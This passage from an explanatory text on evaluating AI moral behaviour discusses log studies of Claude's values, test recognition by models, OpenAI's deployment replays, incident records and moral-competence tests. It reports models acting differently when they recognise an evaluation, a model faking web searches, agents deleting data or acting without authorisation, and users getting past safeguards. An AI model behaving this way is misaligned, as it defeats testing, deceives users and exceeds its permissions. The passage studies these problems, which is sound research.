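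Claude then read these conversations and listed the values in its own replies. Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that guides a reply, whether or not the reply mentions it. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the value might be "personal agency". For users, the researchers counted only explicitly stated values. They found 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users. Claude's most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

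Claude also classified how it had responded to the user's values. In 35.7% of the conversations the user expressed no values, so the table also gives the shares with those conversations excluded.

| Response to the user's values | All 308,210 conversations (%) | Conversations with values to respond to (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2 | 43.9 |
| Mild support | 14.5 | 22.6 |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6 | 14.9 |
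| Reframing | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| Mild resistance | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Strong resistance | 3.0 | 4.7 |

Claude most typically resisted strongly when users valued rule-breaking and the like, often while trying to get harmful or explicit content. The logs also contained a few unplanned values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which appeared in about one conversation in 10,000. These helped the researchers find users who might have got around Claude's safeguards. A benchmark would have missed these cases unless its author had thought of the same tricks.

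### How far to trust the counts

The counts are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness, since its training emphasises helpfulness. Six people checked Claude's labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted its list of Claude's values in 79 of the 80 (98.8%) and its classification of the response in 90%. But they were reviewing existing labels, and it is easier to agree with a label than to choose the same one independently. The researchers also didn't test whether the six agreed with each other.

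The results also depend on the instructions. User values were identified in 45% of the conversations using the prompt for explicit values, and in 64% using the prompt about Claude's response, which also counted strongly implied values.

Many of the values the method identifies have little to do with morality. In a public chat where someone wanted shorter product titles for fake food, the researchers' method found helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. If a user asks for a prayer, it may list religious devotion as one of Claude's values. A high count for "transparency" therefore isn't evidence that Claude makes good moral decisions, or that its decisions have good consequences, since the log ends when the user leaves. Claude tended to bring up "healthy boundaries" when people asked for relationship advice, but researchers can't tell from the logs whether those relationships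 improved.

Anthropic published the prompts, the values and their frequencies. Outsiders can run the prompts on public conversations, but they can't repeat the study without the original ones, so they have to trust Anthropic's main counts.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a newer log study, identifies 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe "value judgment distortion potential", meaning roughly that the AI's verdicts might replace the user's own moral judgement. Typically, users asked for a verdict on someone's character or on what to do about a relationship, the AI gave a definite one, and the users appeared to accept it. This is more worrying than the result from Jin and colleagues' discussion groups, where most students kept their original choice. But users may later ignore a verdict they accepted in the chat, and those who reject one may leave without saying so.

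### Models that recognise a test

Logs exist only once a system is in use, but developers want to know how it will behave before then. They usually test it on invented scenarios, but many language models can identify these as tests, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Suppose that a care robot overrides 1% of refusals in situations it classifies as tests and 5% in situations it classifies as real. If it always distinguishes tests from real use, the developers will measure a rate of 1%, but the rate in the hospital will be 5%. Running more tests would make the developers' estimate more precise without correcting this error. The error can also go the other way, because a model might behave worse in a simulation if it classifies the situation as one where nobody can get hurt.

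*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measures how well models recognise tests, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC is the probability that a random evaluation scores higher than a random real conversation, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

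The score partly depends on which model wrote the replies in the transcripts. Real coding sessions averaged 0.41 when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the replies and 0.60 when a Gemini model did. So a model can seem better at recognising tests just because the researchers collected the real conversations from a different product.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore examines the internal activity of six models as they process prompts. In all six, a simple statistical classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. The activity therefore carries information about the difference, but the classifier may partly be detecting that test prompts look like exam questions. The best evidence that awareness affects behaviour comes from other researchers'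 experiments, cited by Li and colleagues, in which strengthening or removing the internal signal changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

This is a serious problem for moral tests because most of them use artificial dilemmas, such as people tied to a tram track, which users seeking practical help hardly ever describe. Doing well on such a benchmark shows how a model answers benchmark questions, but not whether it would give the same answers to a worried daughter asking for help. Testing the model with different wordings won't settle this if every version still looks like a test.

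### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used old conversations to forecast how a new model would behave after release. They took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including prohibited sexual content and lies about using a tool. After the release, the researchers repeated the count on real traffic to check the forecast.

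The replayed conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than the traditional tests were. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify transcripts, labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and 99% to 100% of traditional tests as evaluations. If the imaginary care robot above classified 5% of both real and replayed refusals as tests, it would override 4.8% of refusals in either setting, and the forecast would be right.

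The forecasts were decent but uneven, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts covers only the forbidden content, where it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 92% for the replay. This is unusually direct evidence that a test made of hard cases can fail to predict what happens in ordinary use.

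The replay did less well against a much simpler forecast that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the replay would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. It came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It also greatly underestimated one behaviour, in which some models used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. The team fixed the GPT-5.4 predictions before anyone had looked at the results, but used a version of the method that they had updated after the model's release, so the predictions weren't forecasts in the strictest sense.

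Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real system, not from changes in what users asked. This matters for agents that do more than talk, because the files, websites and tools they act on are much harder to copy than a conversation. For coding agents, the team had another language model imitate the tools. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair initially chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable, once the imitator could see the original session and the code as it stood at the time.

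Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method that relies on public data. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which would misbehave less.

Nobody has yet shown that replay can forecast the quality of moral decisions. That would require a grader that can recognise a bad decision, which in turn requires a reference standard. Replay also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show what the user does next. When a patient refuses medication, the robot's first reply may matter less than what it does after the patient refuses again.

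### Rare failures

OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Incident records can reveal such failures. In 2026, several incidents showed agents acting in ways that their developers had not expected. Some records are public, and Li and colleagues include coding sessions from a collection in which agents had deleted data or taken actions that nobody had authorised. One well-documented incident is enough to refute the claim that an agent never does something, and it shows that the behaviour can occur outside a simulation. But it cannot show how often the behaviour occurs, because nobody knows how many similar sessions went well or how many failures went unreported. A company may also have the longest list of incidents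 because it investigates its agents carefully.

### Privacy, selection and comparison

Privacy rules limit what researchers can learn from logs. In the Anthropic study, no human read the sampled conversations, and the software discarded any feature that appeared in only one or a few of them. This protects users but can also hide the rare failures safety researchers most want to see. The software also couldn't relate more than two features at once, so Huang and colleagues had to sample another 1.5 million conversations to study Claude's values, the user's values and the type of response together.

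Selection is a problem because users decide what to discuss, with which model, and whether the company may study it. OpenAI's replays left out users who hadn't agreed to let the company use their data, as well as business customers, conversations with attachments and "Temporary Chats". Someone with an embarrassing moral problem may be especially likely to withhold permission or use a Temporary Chat. Different models also attract different requests. In the same week, 62% of conversations with Claude 3 Opus required judgement, compared with 43% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the two models express different values, the difference in requests may be the reason. Giving both models the same conversations, as in a replay, would remove this problem.

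Logs also lack a comparison group. A patient who takes her pill after talking to a robot might have taken it anyway, and the log can't show what she would have done if a nurse had asked her instead.

A hospital could deal with much of this by introducing the robot in stages. At first, the robot would only record what it would do about each refusal, while nurses made the decisions. The developers would use these records to predict in writing how often it would override a refusal, call a nurse or give up. Next, the robot would act on one or two wards, with a nurse able to stop it. The remaining wards would then receive it in random order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. Wards still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Comparing wards in the same week would prevent a flu outbreak or a change of staff rules from being mistaken for an effect of the robot.

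Outside reviewers could read a random sample of conversations from patients who had agreed to this. To see whether the patients who agreed were unusual, the hospital could compare them with everyone else on totals that don't require recordings, such as missed doses and complaints. The developers would have to keep the same version of the software throughout, or the trial would mix results from different versions of the robot.

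Such a trial also has to be large enough to detect rare failures, which Tennant and colleagues' 100 simulation runs could have missed. To rule out an override rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the robot would have to handle about 300 refusals without overriding any. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would require about 3,000 refusals.

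## Testing whether the right answer comes from the right reasons

Even a trial with 3,000 refusals covers only the kinds of refusal that come up during it. Suppose two care robots do equally well in a trial on a surgical ward. One respects a refusal if the patient understands what skipping the dose would mean, and the other respects it if the patient speaks clearly. On this ward, almost everyone who understands also speaks clearly, and those too confused to understand tend to mumble, so the robots make the same decision 98 times out of 100. The hospital then sends both robots to a stroke ward, where 40 of every 100 patients who refuse a dose understand what skipping it would mean but can't speak clearly. The second robot wrongly overrides those 40 refusals.

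This is another case of equifinality, so observing more refusals in the surgical ward would hardly help tell the robots apart. But someone who knew what each robot was responding to could have predicted the failure without a second trial. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about mathematics. Nobody would call a system good at maths for perfectly predicting people's answers, because it would also reproduce their mistakes, such as those that come from believing that division always makes numbers smaller.

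Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the difference between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. They draw it in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, a Nature article by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. Both robots on the surgical ward performed well, but only one was competent in this sense. The team argues that competence is probably the best evidence that a system will perform reliably at scale, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the team teaches philosophy.

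### Raising the price of helping

Researchers usually can't find an agent's reasons by looking inside it. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues note in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) that most modern agents are hard to interpret even with full access to their internal numbers. An overlapping team took up the same problem in *The Puzzle of Evaluating Moral Cognition in Artificial Agents* (2023).

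Mao and colleagues introduce their solution with the example of a man who volunteers at a charity, either to help the community or to impress a date. He may lie about his motive or not know it himself. But the charity could send his date to work elsewhere, or make his shifts longer, and see whether he still turns up. Animal researchers might similarly require 2 responses for the first reward, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, and use the point where the animal gives up to measure how much it wants the reward.

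To try this on artificial agents, the team built a small simulated world with red and yellow fruit on trees and shrubs. A tall agent can reach and digest all of it, but can't tell the colours apart. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The tall agent never needs the short one. A helping event occurs when the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks that fruit and drops it, and the short agent eats it.

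Mao and colleagues put a desert between the red and yellow patches. A tall agent that crosses it to help can't eat on the way, so a larger desert means a longer trip without food. They trained the agents with deserts of size 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15, and tested them on sizes 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20. All the test sizes except 0 were new to the agents, and sizes 16, 18 and 20 were larger than any in training. The agents had stopped learning by then, but each had a memory that let it adjust to its current surroundings.

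The tall agent's reward at each step is

r′ = r − β × max(R_tall − R_short, 0)

where r is what it has just eaten and R is a running total of an agent's recent fruit. At each step, the program keeps 97.5% of the old total and adds whatever the agent has just eaten. The tall agent thus loses points when it gets ahead of its partner, and β sets how many. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

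To measure cost insensitivity, the researchers counted the helping events in each episode and plotted the count against the size of the desert, which set the cost of helping. They compared the resulting curves rather than reducing each one to a single number. Agent A consistently helped more than Agent B as the cost rose, and Agent C stopped helping once there was any cost.

The test thus ranked the agents in the same order as the weights the researchers had given them. This would be circular as a finding about morality, but it is a reasonable check on a new test because the correct order was already known. There was only one agent for each value of β, so it's unclear how much the curves would change if someone repeated the training.

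### What else could keep an agent helping?

A simpler example with percentages makes the inference easier to examine. Two invented ward robots pick up call buttons that patients have dropped. When the button is close by, both do so 90% of the time. When it is at the far end of the ward and the trip means missing a turn at the charger, the first robot still helps 85% of the time and the second only 20%. One simple index is the share of helping that survives the higher cost:

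- first robot: 85 / 90 ≈ 0.94
- second robot: 20 / 90 ≈ 0.22

Testing only the nearby buttons would not have revealed any difference between the two robots. The first robot's persistence might mean that it cares about patients, while the second helps only when it's convenient, but the first robot's battery gauge may also be broken. If the robot doesn't register that the trip uses a lot of power, its persistence isn't evidence of its motives.

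Mao and colleagues anticipate this problem. Before calling one agent more moral than another, they require it to be less sensitive to cost when the behaviour is morally relevant, and also to adapt to cost when the behaviour is morally neutral. For the ward robots, the neutral task could be straightening a pile of leaflets:

| | Call button, near (%) | Call button, far (%) | Leaflets, near (%) | Leaflets, far (%) |
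|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices cost, gives patients priority | 90 | 85 | 90 | 25 |
| Broken gauge | 90 | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| Helps when convenient | 90 | 20 | 90 | 25 |

The leaflets show that the gauge is broken, but it would be quicker to offer the robot a short and a long route to the same patient. If it chooses between them at random, it probably isn't registering distance.

Mao and colleagues did not run the neutral half of their test, and they say they can't yet conclude anything about their agents' moral cognition. They doubt that the agents would pass, because they think the tall agents would be unlikely to understand the difference and change their behaviour if the short agent were absent.

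The published reward formula gives another reason for doubt. A fruit adds 1 to the tall agent's running total when eaten, 0.975 at the next step, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.975) = 40. While the tall agent is ahead, the formula subtracts β times this amount from its reward, so for a fruit worth 1 point, Agent A eventually loses 30 points, Agent B 20 and Agent C 10, ignoring any discount on later rewards. Taken literally, the formula makes all three agents worse off for eating whenever they are ahead, so going hungry in the desert is then no sacrifice. An agent could also close the gap by eating less and helping nobody, much as being equally poor was enough for Tennant and colleagues' equality agents. The actual program may scale these terms differently. The simplest way to find out whether helping was a sacrifice would be to report how much reward the tall agents gave up by helping.

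The count of helping events also depends on both willingness and opportunity. Even an agent that did nothing but help would help less often in a larger desert because each trip takes longer. This affects all three agents, so it probably doesn't explain their order, but a falling curve doesn't necessarily mean that motivation is weakening. Measuring the share of opportunities that the agent took, as with the call buttons, would avoid the problem.

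A robot can pass even the complete test for the wrong reasons. Suppose its designers give it an enormous reward for every call button it picks up. It will cross the ward for call buttons and ignore distant leaflets, just as a robot that gives patients priority would, so it will pass both parts of the test. Making the objects harder to reach shows how strong the robot's motive is, but not what the motive is. To find that out, the researcher has to remove the suspected reward, as the charity did by sending the date elsewhere. If the robot then stops picking up call buttons, it was working for the reward. But this method works only for rewards the researcher has thought of, and for a learning agent it may be unclear whether the training reward counts as an ulterior motive or as the source of its values.

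A good agent should also be sensitive to some costs. The robot should delay fetching the call button if it would have to leave a patient who is about to fall. A robot that fetches it anyway scores higher on cost insensitivity, even though it does its job worse.

### Questions the model hasn't seen

With language models, the worry is more about whether they reason at all than about what drives them. Haas and colleagues name three challenges for tests of moral competence, including one they call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that evaluators struggle to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the problem slightly differently, as superficial imitation of moral reasoning without stable commitments.

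New cases should reveal reliance on memorised text. Researchers need to ask about the same case in many ways to detect unstable commitments, because an answer to a new case could be sound once and change the next time.

Haas and colleagues want to test both a model's answers and its reasons. They argue that tests written for people are unsuitable because they look for human errors, and because the questions, answers and commentary are already in the models' training data. They call for new adversarial cases that a model can't pass by giving the answer the questioner seems to favor. One of their examples, which is probably rare in training data, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want evaluators to repeat each scenario with different wordings and formats. In one study they cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions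 depending on whether they had to write a brief open reply or pick from a list.

Another challenge is moral multidimensionality, which means that whether an act is right depends on many interacting considerations. People usually disapprove of lying to a spouse, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore propose test questions in which both morally relevant and irrelevant details can be changed. The remaining challenge they identify is pluralism, which UAB Reporter describes as variation in morality across domains and cultures.

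Joshua May, the philosopher on the team at Birmingham, told the same outlet that he doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, though future ones might. This is his judgement, since he also says that tests for it don't exist yet. The answer also depends on what "competence" includes. If it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models lack it whatever they score, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether an agent's decisions depend on the relevant considerations.

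### Finding what matters among the details

An agent has to notice the relevant facts before it can respond to them. Kilov and colleagues call this moral sensitivity, and define it as the ability to identify morally relevant features in noisy, unfiltered information. Most tests, including nearly all those that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, don't measure it, because they leave out irrelevant details. A typical case describes a situation in a few sentences and ends with a question about what the person should do.

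Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much this helps. The first used 12 cases from published collections. Six language models and 22 members of the public listed up to five morally relevant features of a case, weighted them, gave reasons, recommended an action and identified what other information would help. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers on each of these five tasks.

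The second experiment had 12 new cases based on unpublished stories, with neutral language and plenty of irrelevant detail. In one of them, a volunteer for a cat rescue inspects the home of a family that has offered to take a cat. The story mentions the recent rain, a passing train and the volunteer's build, and also that the family's three children are thin, wear clothes with holes and try to hug the stranger. The volunteer rejects the home, and his boss tells him to keep quiet about what he saw. The children may need help, although the case appears to be about a cat.

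This time, 12 professional philosophers answered too, and 586 people compared the answers. Kilov and colleagues analysed the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score and uses the logistic formula from the Moral Machine models to turn the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. The public's answers have a score of 0. A model with a score of 0.33 should therefore beat them 58% of the time, and one with −0.35 should beat them 41% of the time. Converted in this way, the results for identifying the relevant features look like this, where "n.s." means no significant difference from the public:

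| | Published cases: beats the public (%) | New cases with buried facts: beats the public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | n.s. |
| o1 | 56 | n.s. |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | n.s. | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Philosophers | Not tested | n.s. |

In the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. In the new cases, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and two of those, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighting them. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion. The weakness therefore seems to be in the early steps, which are already done for the model in most benchmarks.

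Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. The direction is interesting, but even Claude, the weakest system here, would still win about four comparisons in ten. The cause is also hard to identify because the two experiments used different stories, and the second set may have been harder for models for reasons unrelated to buried facts. GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, rewrote the stories for the second set, which may have made them easier for it. A cleaner test would use each story twice, once with the irrelevant details and once without.

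The human baseline also changed. Every score is relative to the public's, so the models would seem to have got worse if the second group of people had written better answers. Kilov and colleagues also collected several answers to each case from the public and entered only the best one, chosen partly for having the most extensive and persuasive justifications, but they entered each model's first answer. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second weaker evidence against them.

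The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five tasks. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday stories, or perhaps the raters, who weren't philosophers, couldn't recognise better answers. On average, 72% to 73% of raters agreed on the winner of a comparison. If eight raters chose at random, the larger group would still contain 64% of them on average. Kilov and colleagues confirmed that the agreement was better than chance, but the difference was small.

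These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table doesn't show how current models perform. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is a later attempt to measure moral sensitivity.

### Changing one fact

An agent that lists the right considerations may still ignore them when it decides. Researchers can check this with a minimal pair, two versions of a case that differ in a single fact. A relevant fact should change the decision, or at least make it more or less likely, while an irrelevant fact should leave the decision the same.

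For the care robot, the base case might be:

*Mrs Hall, 78, is wearing blue pyjamas. She refuses her evening blood pressure tablet. She says that it makes her dizzy, that she knows her blood pressure may rise, and that she will talk to the doctor tomorrow.*

In the relevant variant, she says instead that the tablet belongs to the woman who lives in her television. In the irrelevant variant, her pyjamas are green. The researcher runs each version many times and records how often the agent calls a nurse at once instead of accepting the refusal. Three invented agents might give these results:

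| | Base case (%) | Relevant fact changed (%) | Irrelevant fact changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 90 | 11 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 90 | 60 |

All three agents do equally well on the base case, so a benchmark made of such cases couldn't distinguish them. Agent 2 would pass any audit that only checks whether its decisions stay the same when irrelevant details change, but it accepts refusals from patients who don't know what they are refusing. Agent 3 responds to the patient's confusion, but also to her pyjamas. Only Agent 1 responds to the relevant fact and very little else. To identify it, the test needs pairs of cases that differ in a relevant fact and pairs that differ in an irrelevant one.

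The number of runs matters. With 50 runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 10% is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 0.06

or 6 percentage points. Agent 1's extra point for green pyjamas is therefore no evidence of anything, and an irrelevant detail would have to shift the rate by about 12 points before the researcher could be fairly sure it had an effect.

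Good pairs are hard to write. If the relevant variant simply stated that Mrs Hall was confused, an agent could pass by reacting to the word "confused", so the version above makes the reader infer it. The researcher could also add a pair where the word appears but doesn't matter, for example because Mrs Hall is confused by the television remote. A fact that is irrelevant in one case may also be crucial in another. The day of the week doesn't matter for Mrs Hall's evening tablet, but it would for a drug she takes once a week.

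Changing one fact at a time also misses interactions between facts, such as when a surprise party excuses a lie. To find these, the researcher has to change several facts together, and as with robustness audits, she can't test every combination. Ten facts with two settings each already make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of one story.

A minimal pair is good evidence that a fact affects the decision, because the researcher changed only that fact. This evidence doesn't depend on the agent's own explanation. But, like cost insensitivity, it can't fully reveal a motive. An agent might call a nurse for confused patients because doing so protects them, or because its training penalised anything that could get the hospital sued. Further pairs could separate these motives, for example by stating that the hospital has no legal liability, but each pair rules out only the motive it was written for.

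### People fail these tests too

One objection is that people would do badly too. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study contradicted their own earlier answers, and the students in Bostyn and colleagues' study did not always act as they had said they would. If moral competence means never being swayed by irrelevant details, perhaps nobody has it, and it would be odd to demand it only of machines.

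As the objection says, one failed pair doesn't show that an agent lacks competence. Competence has to come in degrees, so tests should measure how much irrelevant facts sway an agent compared with relevant ones. People should take the same tests to provide a baseline, and Mao and colleagues designed their cost test partly for this purpose. Zhu and Lazar report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that incidental emotional context can shift language models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Whether that is alarming depends partly on how much the same context would shift people's judgements.

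Zhu and Lazar also warn against reading failures as proof of inability. In their experiment with marking schemes, four small models covered 81% to 86% of the experts' points, but their open answers to the same cases scored only 53% to 58%. The models evidently had much of the knowledge but didn't use it in their answers, which would still be a problem for a hospital relying on those answers.

A hospital wants to know whether a robot will make good decisions on its wards. If pyjama colour affects those decisions, the hospital should fix the robot or not use it, even if some nurses have similar quirks. A person who explains a hard case well has probably understood it, since no one can memorise every published discussion of ethics. A language model's good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding, so the model needs the additional tests more than a person does.

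Copies of a machine share its errors, which is a further reason to be stricter with machines. Suppose 100 nurses are each swayed by a different irrelevant detail. A colleague will often notice a nurse's mistake, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. If 100 wards use copies of one robot that is swayed by quiet voices, every copy will tend to make the same mistake with the same kind of patient, so asking another copy won't help.

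## Whether agreement with people shows that an agent decides well

The claim that a quiet voice is irrelevant to whether a robot should respect a refusal is a moral judgement, which no experiment established. The tests with Mrs Hall depend on judgements like this one, as does every score that counts some answers as correct. Surveys, experiments and logs record what people judge and do, but the claim that an agent decides well is about what it should do.

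### The missing premise

Suppose a care robot and a sample of the public judge 100 cases in which a patient refuses a dose. A paper might reason like this:

1. In 92 of the 100 cases, the robot chose the action that most people favoured.
2. The action that most people favoured was the right one.
3. Therefore, the robot chose rightly in 92 of the 100 cases.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but the survey supports only the first. Surveying ten times as many people would make that premise more certain but would not support the second. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". A paper that reports only an agreement score leaves the reader to supply the second premise.

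If we assume only that the majority is usually right, the score is a poor measure of how often the robot is right. Suppose each case has two options and the majority is right in 90 of the 100 cases. The robot is right in only 82 if its eight disagreements are all in cases where the majority is right, and in 98 if they are all in cases where the majority is wrong. A robot that always copied the majority would be right in 90, so a robot that scores 92% could be better or worse than one that copies the majority.

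Researchers can check a program that recognises animals against the facts, because a photo either shows a giraffe or it doesn't. Moral decisions are harder to check. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that the existence of objective moral values is controversial, and that even people who believe in them admit they are hard to identify. They add that it isn't clear what should guide the choice of a standard.

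### Four candidate standards

The obvious standard for judging an agent's decisions is the majority view, since people arguably deserve a say in decisions that affect them. Seth Baum (2020) considers this argument and another, that a crowd is wiser than an individual, in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on AI that follows society's combined ethical views. Whether the crowd is wiser depends on how reliable its members are. If 101 people judge a case independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Baum also notes that the argument from crowd wisdom needs an independent standard of what counts as a better answer, because comparing a crowd's answers with themselves can't show that the crowd is wise.

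Tolmeijer and colleagues object that moral views differ between cultures, and that Americans are roughly evenly divided on questions such as abortion and euthanasia. Even wide agreement doesn't make a view right. Until about 150 years ago, people in much of the world accepted slavery, and a machine scored on agreement with them would have lost points for classifying it as wrong.

Ethicists have studied the arguments and might correct a mistaken or self-serving majority. However, they too are sometimes deeply divided on fundamental questions, and some critics doubt that they have any special expertise. Even the outside ethicists who tested GenEth sometimes split evenly. The choice of experts therefore partly determines the answers. A panel of utilitarians could easily grade the same robot differently from a panel of philosophers who think that some acts are wrong whatever good they do.

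Anyone can look up the law, but it leaves large gaps. Lying is legal in most situations, as Tolmeijer and colleagues observe, yet people would be outraged if a "moral" machine constantly deceived them. Laws can also be unjust, as those that permitted slavery were. They work better as restrictions, especially in fields with detailed rules, such as warfare. A law on consent might forbid the care robot to hide a tablet in a patient's soup, but it probably wouldn't settle how often the robot may ask again.

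The last candidate is what people would judge after careful reflection. It is attractive because people's first answers are often unstable, as the kidney studies showed. Some writers on AI propose that a very advanced system should work out what people would want if they had thought everything through. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves moral views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded through argument that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks common sense was better here. Benatar could reply that disliking a conclusion doesn't refute it, and collecting more opinions wouldn't settle their disagreement.

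Researchers would also have to decide whether people should reflect alone or in groups, for how long, and what to do about contradictions that remain. Discussion may correct one person's mistakes, but it can also produce groupthink. Even so, reflection seems the best of the four standards where it is practical, because people who know the facts and have heard the objections are less likely to make mistakes. For the care robot, the researchers could explain what a missed dose does, let participants hear from patients and nurses, and ask for their judgements again a week later.

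The choice between standards matters less in easy cases. Nearly everyone would agree that a robot shouldn't tell a patient that her blood pressure tablet is a vitamin. Tolmeijer and colleagues think the problem has limited practical importance for this reason, at least if designers restrict machines to ordinary situations. That is hard to do, because the robot or its supervisor has to notice when a situation stops being ordinary. Agreement between standards also doesn't prove them right, since public opinion and the law once both accepted slavery. But a robot that fails where all four standards agree very probably has a serious fault, whichever standard is best.

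### Whose views, and how to combine them

A researcher who uses people's views as the standard for an agent's decisions must still decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. Baum calls these three decisions standing, measurement and aggregation.

For the care robot, standing might go to patients alone, or also to relatives, nurses and taxpayers. Elections exclude children, but people under 15 make up about a quarter of the world's population. Future generations and animals can't answer a survey. Baum worries that a farm robot that learned its values only from humans would treat livestock as badly as factory farms do now.

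Measuring people's values is difficult because people often act in ways they think they shouldn't. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would waste energy, while one that drove the way she says she should would save it, and either could be described as following her values. He also cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means not valuing the future at all. Much of this variation seems to come from how the studies measured the rates.

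Aggregation can change the answer even if everyone agrees about who counts and what they think. Suppose 100 people rank three responses to a refusal:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Accept it | Call a nurse | Keep persuading |
| 35 | Keep persuading | Call a nurse | Accept it |
| 25 | Call a nurse | Keep persuading | Accept it |

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so accepting the refusal wins with 40 votes. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so calling a nurse wins with 125 points, against 95 for persuading and 80 for accepting. A third rule drops the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' second choices, so persuading wins by 60 to 40. All three rules are in use somewhere, and each gives the robot a different "view of the public" to match.

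In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation, which combines different people's views, from moral aggregation, which combines considerations such as values within a decision. They say that work on aligning AI with human values often relies on social aggregation only implicitly. For example, a researcher who averages several raters' scores to get the "correct" answer has adopted a voting rule, perhaps without noticing.

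The voters can't settle the rules themselves either, because someone must first decide who votes on them and how. Seth Baum points out that women in the United States got the vote when men voted to give it to them. He concludes that designers can't avoid moral choices by passing them on to society. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, he considers people who deliberately manipulate the result, in the most extreme case by using genocide to change who belongs to society. A company testing its own robot faces a much milder temptation to recruit survey participants who already like it.

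### A vote by 1.3 million people

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system of this kind using data from the Moral Machine website. The website was originally created to study how people judge its dilemmas, but the team realised they could also use the answers to automate the decisions.

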